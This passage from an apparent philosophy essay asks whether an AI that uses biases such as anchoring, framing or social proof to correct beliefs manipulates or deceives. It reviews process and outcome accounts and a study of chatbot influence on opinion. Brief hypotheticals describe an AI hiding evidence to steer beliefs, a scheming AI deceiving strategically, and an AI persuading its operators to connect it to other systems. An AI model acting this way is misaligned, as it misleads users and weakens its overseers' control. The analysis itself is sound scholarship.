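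There is less evidence about the cues in the test cases. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews a handful of experiments on other nudges, none on anchoring. Disclosure had no detectable influence on the effect of messages about what other people do when the messages encouraged charitable donations or healthier snacks, but it weakened the effect of one that encouraged people to choose a risky lottery. Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, disclosure clearly weakened the default in only one, where it cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent.

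Michaelsen also doubts that disclosure always makes a nudge transparent. In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what they had just read. In two others, about a third noticed the default, an option the researchers had preselected, and fewer than 60 percent did even when a message pointed it out. If people miss the disclosure, its failure to weaken the nudge is weak evidence of what they would do if they understood it. Disclosure can also act as a nudge itself, and in one study it changed behavior slightly more than the default did.

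Still, the experiments suggest that hiddenness and bias are separate features, since an influence that is no longer hidden can keep much of its bias. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* similarly distinguishes two worries about autonomy. The first, which is the only one disclosure addresses, is that people may not know something is influencing them. The second is that the influence may work through features, such as an anchor, that they themselves consider meaningless.

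The effect of announcing the influence in the test cases depends on what people are told. If the tutor in ANCHOR says, "I picked 30 because it is near the right answer and will pull your guess toward it," the number becomes testimony. The learner then has an excellent reason to move toward 30, and little or none of her move is excess shift. In the advance-directive experiment, by contrast, the disclosure removed whatever evidence the default seemed to offer. So disclosing the method can sometimes remove the bias as well, but only if the disclosure gives people the missing reason. If the AI in SOCIAL PROOF says only that reminders about the majority tend to work, the listener learns nothing more about the climate.

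### Not caring whether the listener sees a reason

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to change what someone thinks, feels or does, but chooses the method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to her. A method reveals reasons if it helps her believe or do what the reasons support because she recognizes them. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can.

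The account suits AI because it doesn't require intentions. Klenk counts a recommender system as manipulative if its function is to select videos that hold people's attention, whatever anyone intended. Klenk admits that every generative AI system might count as manipulative by this standard, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk tries to state the necessary care as two conditions:

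- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
- Any method the speaker chose would have revealed reasons to the listener.

A speaker who fails either condition manipulates. Klenk adds the condition about any chosen method because of an imaginary speaker who can reach Mr. Spock only through written proofs. Without it, this speaker could never manipulate Spock, because proofs always reveal reasons to him, and that seems wrong. But taken literally, the added condition doesn't help, because any method the speaker chose would still be a proof. Requiring that a concern for reasons explain the speaker's choice captures the point better.

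On this account, a speaker who cares a great deal about the truth can still be manipulative. For example, an AI whose developers want people to have accurate beliefs about vaccines might try a hundred messages and keep whichever one leaves the most people with the right belief. The AI cares whether the belief is true, but not whether people see why. Klenk rejects a rival definition on which manipulators are careless about whether the outcome is reasonable. Someone who cares about the outcome but not the process seems manipulative to Klenk, while someone who cares only about the process doesn't.

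All three test cases then count as manipulation if the AI chose its words only because they would move the listener toward the truth, but not if it also chose them to show her a reason. An AI that says "999 of 1,000" only because the phrase is effective is manipulating her, while an AI with an identical transcript is not if it chose the phrase because people understand the risk better that way. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. In FRAME the two might be the same, but in ANCHOR they clearly differ, since a tutor with that aim might have helped the learner count the countries she knows in Africa.

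The winning message might be a clear explanation of the trial data, which people read, understand and change their minds over for the reasons it gives. On Klenk's view the AI would still be manipulating them, because it would have used an irrelevant photograph if that had scored higher, but it is hard to see what these readers could object to. Klenk's politician looks worse, but perhaps only because the voters wrongly assume that she shares their concern for the environment. A lawyer who shows the jury a genuine alibi only because it will win the case doesn't seem to manipulate them. A speaker who doesn't care about reasons will sooner or later find that something else works better, so this carelessness is a good predictor of manipulation, but it may not be manipulation every time.

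Klenk is unsure about a case in which the speaker has no better method. Because of his opinions about whom to trust, Bart can only take in information that supports voting for Donald Trump. Kelly wants him to vote for Joe Biden, and we suppose that there is ample evidence for doing so. She appeals to Bart's love of donkeys and his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys deserves to win. Kelly may care about reasons and would gladly have used some if Bart could have taken them in. The case resembles Arthur's nudge to Judith, and it shows that even a careful speaker may use a cue that reveals nothing when no reasons will work.

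### Nudges that make people more responsive to evidence

Some nudges help people respond to reasons they would otherwise dismiss. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, calls these "nudges to reason", which change minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. Levy's main example is choosing who delivers a correction. In one experiment, corrections of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative news channel reported them from a conservative think tank. When the channel and think tank were both liberal, conservatives came away with a more negative view of Obama. In another experiment, Republicans who debunked rumors about Obama's health care reform persuaded people on both sides.

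Levy argues that judging the source is part of reasoning, in reply to a critic who could object that choosing the messenger exploits a bias because a correction contains the same evidence whoever delivers it. We have to rely on other people for most of what we know, so we need ways to tell whom to believe. It makes sense to trust people with a good track record and people who seem to wish us well. It also makes sense to take a claim more seriously when the speaker would rather it were false, since they probably needed strong evidence to accept it.

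Levy counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. This replaces the more familiar test of whether a person would endorse the influence if she knew about it. Levy thinks that test often misleads, because people have poor theories of how they reason and may disown processes they depend on. A mechanism that evolved to raise many false alarms, because missing a real danger was so harmful, fails the new test because it doesn't reliably track the truth. Levy's defence therefore doesn't cover a nudge that works through such a mechanism, even if the nudge makes someone more responsive to evidence on a particular occasion.

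ANCHOR does not fit the definition, because the tutor gives the learner no independent evidence to become more responsive to. FRAME fits fairly well. If the words "severe side effects" cause unwarranted alarm, the positive wording avoids that and lets the listener respond to the figure. SOCIAL PROOF fits if the reminder gets her to weigh the post against what she already knew, but not if it just makes her want to agree with her neighbors.

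Levy's main example also has a weakness. When a Republican debunks a rumor about a Democratic policy, that is good evidence against the rumor, partly because a Republican willing to do so is hard to find when the rumor is true. But a speaker who searches through thousands of Republicans can find one who will say almost anything. An audience that doesn't know about the search responds sensibly to the messenger but gives the endorsement more weight than it deserves.

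Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, argues that Levy has answered the wrong objection, because critics of nudging mention bypassed reasoning only as evidence of a kind of deceit that fails to respect people as reasoners. Such deceit can occur without impairing anyone's reasoning. Suppose that exactly two facts bear on a choice, and that a person should choose A if she knows just one of them but B if she knows both. A speaker who tells her only one fact leads her to choose A by good reasoning, but still wrongs her.

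Keeling also imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper print some arguments for the other side, so that its readers become more open to opposing evidence. This treats the readers as if they could not judge for themselves which sources deserve trust. Keeling accepts that many of them never weighed the question. But respect for autonomy concerns how we ought to treat people who can reason, whether or not they have done so.

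Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, agrees that nudges to reason can threaten autonomy, but says that every other way of changing minds, including argument, can too. If the newspaper law is secret, the problem is deception, which defenders of nudging don't recommend. If it is public, it only makes information available, and readers can turn the page. Levy adds that the case for nudges to reason doesn't depend on corrections backfiring, which is at most one result of broader tendencies such as confirmation bias.

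Levy's argument about the newspaper is stronger, but Keeling's case of the missing fact matters more for true beliefs. If A were the right choice, the speaker would have led the listener to the right answer by withholding a fact she needed to judge. None of the test cases works quite like this. The figure in FRAME implies its counterpart, and the listener in SOCIAL PROOF already knows the poll result. But an AI could easily produce a true belief this way, for instance by leaving out a real but misleading study, without saying anything false or appealing to a bias.

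Douglas worries that defences like Levy's justify too much. In one example, prisoners drink too little, so the cafeteria staff spray a hormone into the air that makes them thirsty. Andreas Schmidt's similar defence of nudging assesses a process by how well it serves people's ends in its environment. Thirst generally serves those ends well, so the defence seems to justify the spray. Douglas argues that Levy's later claim that nudges give reasons also extends to some interventions of this kind. Few people would say that the spray treats prisoners as rational agents. Even if a mechanism is generally reliable, it doesn't follow that anyone may trigger it from outside.

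### What the patient can complain about

Piedrahita and Vermaire leave open whether their patient can complain when a health system uses a true but alarming statistic to reduce demand for an operation. He can, even if it was silly of him to let the wording sway him, just as someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked can complain about the thief. He asked about his own risk, but the wording of the answer depended on the hospital's workload. The doctor would have used the same alarming words if the operation had been perfect for him. That remains true even if the operation really is dangerous and he ends up with a true belief.

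The listener in FRAME can't make this complaint if the AI chose the reassuring words because the vaccine is safe and would have chosen others if it were not. She can make the smaller complaint that the AI decided how alarming a risk of 1 in 1,000 should feel and didn't tell her it had done so. With a few more words, it could have said that 999 of 1,000 people have no severe side effects and 1 does, which would have left more of the judgement to her. The order of the two figures might still have influenced her.

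People seem to mind learning about such choices late. According to Michaelsen, some experiments found that people thought worse of whoever set a default when they learned about it afterwards, while others found no such effect when people learned about it in advance.

Appealing to autonomy doesn't settle how serious these complaints are. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation supports a choice she made freely, so it may increase her autonomy overall, but helping her without manipulation still seems like it would have been better. One explanation is that the friend briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long term.

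A speaker who uses a cue to correct a belief could offer the same defence if the belief matters to the listener's plans. Someone with an accurate idea of a vaccine's risks can better decide for herself whether to get it. The defence is weaker for the tutor in ANCHOR, because the learner gets a better estimate of one percentage but has no more control over what she believes and is no better at estimating the next one.

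## Accounts that judge by where the belief ends up

A speaker who has used a cue to correct someone's mistake can defend doing so by pointing out that the listener now believes the truth. This defence carries weight under endpoint tests. Under the simplest such test, an influence on someone's beliefs is acceptable if it makes her more likely to believe the truth.

### Counting true beliefs

This version fits veritism, the view that truth is the basic epistemic good. For a veritist, all that ultimately matters about people's beliefs is how many are true and how many are false. On this view, evidence and careful reasoning are valuable because they usually lead to true beliefs. If a bias also leads to true beliefs, a veritist has no separate reason to object to it.

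In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used this idea to defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, to improve what she believes. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* (2013), Pritchard still called Goldman's paper the only substantive discussion of the subject. One of Goldman's examples is the law of evidence in American criminal trials. Courts often keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's character or past crimes, because jurors tend to give such facts too much weight. On Goldman's view, someone who controls the evidence may withhold some of it if doing so makes the listeners more likely to reach the truth.

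The AI in the three test cases interferes less than a court does, since the listener can look up whatever she likes. But the court has two advantages. Jurors who have not heard about an old conviction can still reason well from what they have heard, whereas the tutor in ANCHOR adds a number that biases the learner's reasoning. A judge can also exclude the conviction without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, but the tutor has to know the answer to pick a helpful number.

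Veritism also approves of some odd ways of helping people. In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio imagines Peter, who is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even in a house full of webs. His friend Jane secretly dusts away the webs and then removes the spiders. Peter's belief is now true, and his evidence supports it, but he would have believed the same thing if Jane had done nothing. If true beliefs are all that matter, Jane's plan succeeds completely. Fratantonio thinks something is still wrong, because Peter doesn't base his belief on his evidence.

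A veritist could reply that the endpoint includes all the beliefs a person goes on to form, and that Peter will be wrong again as soon as he visits someone else's house. The philosopher Daniella Meehan, whose argument Fratantonio discusses, thinks that nudges do badly over the long run because they protect people from a bad habit of thought without correcting it. Meehan also expects people to lose the ability to think critically if they stop exercising it. Fratantonio replies that researchers don't yet know how long the effects of nudges last, and that if nudges can't change people's habits for the better, it is unclear why they should change them for the worse. That reply isn't conclusive, because something can weaken an ability without being able to strengthen it, as a plaster cast does with a muscle.

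Pritchard is broadly sympathetic to Goldman but thinks we have to judge epistemic paternalism by more than whether it produces true beliefs, and that other goods, such as understanding, have a special value of their own. If he is right, raising the chance of a true belief is not enough to make an influence acceptable.

### Truth without extra irrationality

A more careful version of the defence adds a condition about rationality. It holds that a nudge is justified if both of these are true:

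- The listener is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- She is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

On this version, nudged beliefs are often irrational, but the alternative may be no better. Neither condition is enough alone. A nudge that meets only the condition about truth might lead someone to the right answer by making her less rational than she had to be, while meeting only the condition about irrationality might do her no good.

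Whether FRAME meets the condition about irrationality depends on what the AI would otherwise have said. If every way of stating the risk sways people somehow, a listener who hears the positive wording is no more subject to framing than she would have been anyway. The case of the passenger who used the crush on the train to shove his rival showed that an unavoidable influence can still be wrongful. But the condition only compares two beliefs, so whether anyone chose the wording on purpose doesn't affect whether FRAME meets it.

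The comparison changes if there is a neutral frame, and the obvious candidate is one that gives both figures. In the earlier illustration, the figure supported a credence of 0.90 that severe side effects are rare, and listeners ended up at 0.92 after the positive wording and 0.75 after the negative one. Suppose that giving both figures would leave them at 0.90. The positive wording then meets both conditions when compared with the negative wording, but arguably fails them when compared with giving both figures, because it makes listeners slightly overconfident and no better informed.

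One reply, which seems too demanding, is that even a neutral frame that gives both figures does not make the listener's belief rational, because she would have judged differently if the AI had worded the risk differently. A student who answers a clear exam question correctly hasn't reasoned badly just because he would have gotten a confusing version wrong.

ANCHOR meets the condition about irrationality less easily, unless the learner takes the number as a hint, because the tutor could simply have asked for an estimate. The tutor's best reply is that people may always be under the influence of some number or other. If the learner had just read the figure 45 percent in an unrelated context, her own guess of 45 might have been as irrational as her guess of 33. A similar reply is available in SOCIAL PROOF if the climate post displayed thousands of likes, because the reminder would then compete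 with a cue that was already influencing the reader. In both cases, the speaker would need some reason to think the listener was already under such an influence.

A nudge that fails one of the two conditions may still be justified, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. Even their sufficiency is doubtful, because they compare the nudge only with no nudge. A tutor could meet both and still have had a good explanation ready that would have worked just as well. Goldman's method of withholding evidence is another alternative to nudging. If health officials held back reports of rare side effects, the public could still reason well from the remaining evidence, so the resulting beliefs might be more rational than nudged ones. Defenders of nudging answer that holding back evidence restricts people's freedom to inquire and may drive some of them to conspiracy theories. Officials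 would also still have to choose how to frame the remaining evidence.

The conditions concern whether a nudge is a justified way to improve someone's beliefs, not whether it is manipulative. Arthur's nudge to Judith probably meets both, since a different bias would otherwise have led her to a false belief. But someone who thinks Arthur manipulated her can accept this and say he was right to do it.

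### The beliefs a person would endorse

Christian Tarsney's endpoint test is a definition, and it replaces the truth with the listener's own considered opinion. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines two terms:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to leave the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
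- A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to leave her behavior in that choice further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been presented with all the relevant available information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that she takes in everything she sees or reasons well about it. The standard is low because researchers should be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they conclude, which is impossible with perfectly rational versions of those people.

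A "statement" can be of any length, so the test applies to an AI's whole answer. If an answer begins with the evidence against a claim and ends with stronger evidence for it, the opening paragraph might mislead a reader on its own, but that doesn't make the whole answer deceptive.

The three test cases target beliefs, so in Tarsney's terms they raise the question of deception, which he defines much more broadly than the traditional account, on which the speaker must cause a false belief on purpose. They raise the question of manipulation only if the new belief affects a choice, such as whether the listener in FRAME gets vaccinated. The verdicts on deception and manipulation can differ. Suppose she has just recovered from the disease and would, if she knew all the facts, wait three months before getting the vaccine. An exaggerated fear of side effects was keeping her away, and once the AI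 corrects it, she books an appointment for tomorrow. The AI's statement brought her closer to the right belief about side effects but further from the choice she would endorse. If it tends to have this effect on her, it is manipulative by Tarsney's definition, even if the AI persuaded her with excellent evidence.

Tarsney uses credences to explain what "further from" means. Suppose a listener has a credence *p* of 0.6 in a claim, and would have a credence *q* of 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement is deceptive if it tends to lower her credence, or to raise it so much that she ends up further from *q* than she started. She started 0.1 below *q*, so any final credence from 0.6 to 0.8 is acceptable. If the statement takes her to 0.78, she is a little too confident, but the statement isn't deceptive. If it takes her to 0.85, it is deceptive even if the claim is true, whereas under a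 test based on truth alone, any increase in her credence in a true claim would be acceptable. If she had started at 0.7, any change would have moved her further from *q*.

The rule allows more overshoot when the listener starts further from *q*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, complete certainty is 0.2 from *q*, while the listener started 0.3 from it. Tarsney also mentions the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in the earlier worked example, which penalizes false certainty heavily. By that measure, the highest acceptable credence is about 0.96. An AI could therefore use a cue to leave the listener at 0.95, far more confident than she would be if she had read everything, and this still wouldn't count as deceiving her. A stricter rule could forbid any overshoot, but then a speaker whose good evidence impressed someone slightly too much would also count as deceptive.

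ANCHOR passes easily because anyone with access to the facts can find out the true percentage, and the learner's estimate moves toward it. It doesn't matter how the number changed her estimate. FRAME probably passes too. Surprisingly, though, under this definition the plain statement that 1 in 1,000 people has severe side effects is deceptive if its negative wording moves a listener from 0.8 to 0.75 when she would settle on 0.90 after reading everything. SOCIAL PROOF depends on what the listener would think after studying the evidence about the climate, and she might still be wrong.

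### Who decides what is true

Tarsney considers using the truth, or what the evidence supports, as the standard instead. An AI would then deceive people only if it led them away from the correct belief. But this standard would allow, and perhaps require, an AI to mislead people for their own good. The AI could, for example, conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. The same reasoning applied to choices would let it exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise.

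Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs are justified. Tarsney argues that if developers or regulators made that decision, they would in effect be training AI systems to promote their own beliefs and values. Croce notes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that philosophers have written little about who is entitled to interfere with other people's inquiry. The question matters more for AI than for a single judge or teacher, because one company's decision can affect millions of conversations.

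Tarsney adds, less convincingly, that paternalism is generally unnecessary where such judgements are uncontroversial. Hardly any climate scientists doubt that human activity is warming the planet, but plenty of other people do. A claim can be uncontroversial among people who have studied it and still be controversial among the people a fact-checker talks to, and speakers are most tempted to use a cue in those cases.

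Tarsney's definition also probably doesn't rule out the concealment that motivates it. Suppose a listener would conclude, after seeing all the evidence about side effects, that vaccines are generally safe. An AI that hides this evidence from her may bring her closer to the belief she would endorse. If so, its statement isn't deceptive about whether vaccines are safe, though it may well be deceptive about what side effects they have. But if the AI changes the subject and leaves her beliefs about side effects as they were, the definition doesn't cover that either.

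Still, Tarsney's standard gives the AI less freedom than one that only required the resulting belief to be true. If the listener would remain wary of vaccines after seeing all the evidence, an AI that uses concealment to reassure her is deceiving her, even if its developers are right about vaccines. They would have to find out how she would respond to the full evidence.

### Why Tarsney looks at the outcome

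Tarsney gives a practical reason for judging statements by their effects. An AI that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or persuade its operators to connect it to other computer systems, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Philosophers may disagree for a long time about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and regulators can apply a definition based on effects without settling that question.

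Another reason is that process tests seem to rule out influences that do people good. Kenton and colleagues count bypassed deliberation as a possible sign of manipulation. Tarsney objects that an AI might bypass deliberation by being so trustworthy that people simply believe it, or by using intuitions and heuristics to lead them to wise beliefs. Tarsney thinks what matters is whether people would endorse the result on informed reflection.

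The trustworthy AI is a good example, but it doesn't help much with ANCHOR. People who believe a trustworthy source are responding to its record, and they would stop if the record got worse. An anchor would still influence them just as strongly. Tarsney could answer that evaluators should test an AI on many people and many questions, where a system that often used cues to support false claims would do badly. But a system that used them for everything it believed, and was nearly always right, would do very well, and the test would reveal little about how much harm it could do when it was wrong.

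A definition that ignores intentions also counts honest mistakes as deception. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a language model that has falsely learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum post. This answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, because the user would have known better with all the relevant information, but it seems odd to call the model a deceiver. Thormann reserves the term "strategic deception" for systems that represent a claim as false and act on a goal of getting someone to believe it. Thormann also points out that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not deception in general. Tarsney's definition is useful for protecting users, who can be misled even by honest mistakes. Thormann's is useful to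 someone worried about a scheming AI, who needs to know whether the model was mistaken.

A successful case of ANCHOR would not be deception under either definition, because the learner's new estimate is closer to the truth and the tutor isn't trying to mislead her. Any objection to what the tutor did would have to be about how the tutor changed her estimate.

### Endorsing the belief but not the method

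After looking up the figure, the learner could agree that 33 was a much better estimate than 45 and still resent how the tutor led her to it. Tarsney's definition, applied to her belief about the United Nations, does not account for this complaint.

Tarsney's account might still make room for resentment of the method, because people also choose whether to keep relying on an AI, and this choice has its own semi-ideal standard. Suppose the learner trusts the tutor more because her estimates keep turning out well, but would stop using it if she knew how it produced them. The tutor's questions would tend to move her away from the choice she would endorse, so they would be manipulative by Tarsney's definition. Resentment of the method would then be relevant whenever it is strong enough to change what someone would do, but a learner who was annoyed and kept using the tutor would have no complaint.

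The word "endorse" raises a related problem. Tarsney uses it to mean that a better-informed version of the person would consider the belief appropriate for herself in her actual circumstances. A person with all the facts may have no reason to gather more information, but she can still advise her uninformed self to do so. Tarsney says that what someone would endorse in this sense usually matches what she would believe under semi-ideal conditions. With beliefs, the two could differ quite often. Someone who has studied climate science for a month may be almost certain that humans are warming the planet, but she might not want her earlier self, who had read one misleading post and received one reminder, to be equally certain. On this reading, the listener should end up with a belief that fits the evidence she has now, which makes the test much harder to separate from questions about her reasons.

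### When reflection has the same biases

Semi-ideal conditions give people information and time, but they don't remove biases. Suppose the listener in SOCIAL PROOF distrusts scientists so much that even after reading all the evidence, her credence that humans are warming the planet would be only 0.3. If she is at 0.3 now and the reminder moves her to 0.5, the reminder is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although it is accurate and moves her toward the truth. A clear summary of the evidence with the same effect would also be deceptive. An AI that brought her back to 0.3 by telling her what she wanted to hear would not, by this definition, be deceiving her about the climate.

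Tarsney accepts some of this deliberately, because any standard that corrected a person's reasoning would require someone to decide what good reasoning is. This is a serious drawback for a fact-checker, because the people whose reflection goes wrong are often the ones it most needs to reach.

Biases also make the target uncertain, because all the available information about a vaccine still has to be presented in some order and wording. Suppose the listener would settle on 0.75 if the material began with the people who had side effects, and on 0.90 if it began with those who had none. A statement that takes her from 0.78 to 0.85 then moves her away from the first figure and toward the second. There may be no fact about what she would believe under semi-ideal conditions until somebody decides how to present the information. Giving people more time may narrow the gap, but Tarsney's definition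 doesn't guarantee that it will close.

The definition therefore doesn't settle who decides, because someone still has to choose what counts as relevant and how to arrange it. This gives them less power than declaring what is true would, and other people can check their choices more easily.

### The cost of measuring it

To apply the test directly, evaluators would have to compare what people believe before reading the AI's output, what they believe afterward, and what they would endorse after long study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can easily produce many variants of each model.

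Tarsney therefore suggests relying largely on defensive systems, which are AI models that check other models' statements and supply missing context. Tarsney also proposes rules requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. Adding context should also satisfy process tests, because the added information brings people closer to semi-ideal conditions. But Tarsney also suggests training defensive systems by rewarding statements whose effects on people match the results of sustained inquiry. Such a system would receive the same reward for a well-chosen anchor as for a clear explanation if both had the same effect on people.

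### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

An easier approach is to reuse results from studies in which people have thought carefully about a question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. The change between the two surveys gives an idea of how public opinion would shift if people had more time and information. Those conditions are close to what Tarsney means by semi-ideal conditions.

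Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Some proposals concerned taxes, voting and energy, and others concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. People rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

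About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about AI. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. The association did not appear among the people who talked about travel, so merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some of them much better than others.

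Deliberation in the polls had brought people's opinions closer together and reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. The AI conversations did not reduce that gap, and opinions became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their data can't confirm this.

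These results are mildly reassuring about the direction in which the models moved public opinion. They don't measure deception in Tarsney's sense, which concerns what each listener would endorse, because two groups can shift by the same average amount while many of their members move in opposite directions. Most of the questions were also about what the government or AI companies should do, where there is no agreed truth to compare opinions with. All the participants were American, and the polls will go out of date. Poll organisers must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and people who deliberate in groups may change their minds partly to fit in. The benchmark would then partly reflect social proof.

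Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a process that people with different politics can accept. But the benchmark compares changes in opinion, so it can't show how an AI produced them. In a later account of the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests and treating a missing or negative association as a warning sign, but they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

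## Whether a belief produced by a bias can be knowledge

A belief can pass every endpoint test and still be a poor one. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time forms a true belief, and she would still endorse it if she knew all the facts. But most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time, because her belief is true only by luck. A true belief can also be poor because the person holds it for no good reason, or because someone else could easily talk her out of it.

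In a passage of Plato's *Gorgias* that Piedrahita and Vermaire quote, Socrates asks whether rhetoric in the law courts produces knowledge or only belief. Gorgias, who teaches rhetoric for a living, answers that it produces only belief.

### Justification, basing and safety

A person has propositional justification for a claim if she has good enough grounds to believe it. Her belief has doxastic justification only if it also rests on those grounds. The detective who disliked butlers had only propositional justification. Philosophers usually think knowledge requires both.

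Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. On causal accounts, the reasons must help produce or sustain the belief. On doxastic accounts, it is enough that the person thinks her reasons are good reasons for the belief.

Safety concerns whether a belief is true only by luck. Grundmann defines a belief as safe if and only if the method that produced it yields only true beliefs in the actual world and in nearby possible worlds (situations that could easily have come about). The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because a glance a few minutes later would have produced a false belief.

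Whether a belief is safe depends heavily on how we describe the method that produced it. Fratantonio imagines Jenny, who believes whatever she reads in books, including that unicorns exist. Her parents leave her with history books and a single fantasy book. She picks one at random, gets a history book, and learns that the Second World War ended in 1945. Her belief is unsafe if her method is to believe whatever book she picks up, because she could easily have picked the fantasy, but it is safe if her method is to believe history books. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

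### The press officer's photographs

In Grundmann's main example, John, the charismatic leader of a political party, commits a murder. The evidence proves his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a court sentences him to life in prison. But loyalty and confirmation bias keep the party's members from trusting the verdict. Alicia, the court's press officer, decides to use other biases to counter these. She recounts the trial in a way that makes John seem unsympathetic and suspicious, and she picks official photographs in which he looks ugly. Most members come to believe that he is guilty. The question is whether one of them, Mia, now knows it.

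On many theories, Mia doesn't know that John did it. She has plenty of evidence against him, but she formed her belief by asking herself whether she liked him, not from that evidence. Evidentialists would say she lacks knowledge because they hold that justified beliefs must rest on evidence. Virtue theorists would agree, because they think knowledge has to come from the believer's own competence.

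Grundmann gets a different answer from two assumptions. The first is that knowledge is simply safe belief, so it requires neither evidence nor competence. The second is that Mia's method includes something outside her head, namely that Alicia in particular is steering her. If her method were just to respond to how people present a story, it would be unsafe, because people also present false stories persuasively. On Grundmann's description, the method is safe if Alicia would only ever steer her toward the truth.

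Grundmann uses a variation on the stopped clock to argue that methods can extend outside the believer. Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from his grandfather clock. The clock works properly on even days of the month, but on odd days a demon stops it at exactly 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell does the same thing every day and always forms a true belief, but Grundmann thinks he knows the time only on even days. Since only the clock differs, Grundmann concludes that it must be part of the method. He admits that his verdict on Russell is contested, and that it would take further argument to show that Mia's method includes Alicia.

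For the method to be safe, the nudger typically has to meet three conditions:

- She knows the truth about the matter.
- She wants the other person to believe the truth.
- Her nudging is systematic and effective.

If Alicia had flipped a coin to decide whether to promote the truth or a falsehood, she could easily have given Mia a false belief, so Mia's belief would not be knowledge. Grundmann also requires that the listener have no evidence that undermines the new belief. Mia is supposed to meet this condition because the evidence she ignores points to John's guilt.

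This makes her knowledge fragile, and knowledge of this kind may last only as long as the method stays hidden. If Mia found out how Alicia had chosen the photographs, she would have a reason to doubt her belief. She would then no longer know that John was guilty, unless she also had reason to trust Alicia or looked at the evidence.

### Knowledge without reasons

Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in a reply to Grundmann, agree that nudges can produce knowledge but reject his explanation. If a reliable nudger is enough to make a belief safe, and safety is enough for knowledge, then people could know things they have no reason to believe. They compare this with the philosopher Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance without knowing it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York City. His method is reliable, but the belief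 doesn't seem justified, because he isn't aware of any reason for it.

Grundmann answers that Norman has evidence against his own belief, since it looks to him like an unreliable hunch. So the example doesn't show that knowledge always requires evidence for the belief. People also seem to know their own thoughts without inferring them from anything.

But if what Norman knows about hunches undermines his belief, the same should be true of Mia, who has good reason to think that an ugly photograph is a poor guide to whether someone committed murder. One could reply that Norman can tell he has a hunch, while Mia doesn't realise that the photographs persuaded her. But then she would have knowledge where he lacks it only because she understands her own mind less well.

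Matheson and Joly Chock also consider a case in which the photographs persuade only Mia. Alicia's nudging is then ineffective overall, so by Grundmann's conditions Mia doesn't know that John is guilty. It seems unfair for her to lose her knowledge because her colleagues are stubborn. The case is also realistic, and they cite evidence that shocking pictures of the COVID-19 pandemic, such as hospital workers lifting body bags into a refrigerated truck, did little to persuade doubters and even reinforced their doubts.

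Grundmann responds that other people's errors can affect whether someone has knowledge. If a person happens to read a stopped clock only when it is right, the false beliefs of people who read it at other times seem relevant to whether she knows the time. He adds that he could define the method separately for each listener.

If the photographs don't sway the other members, the method has produced no false beliefs, so Mia's belief can still be safe by Grundmann's own definition. Her knowledge is in danger only if the photographs win other members over to John's side. The effectiveness condition therefore seems stricter than safety.

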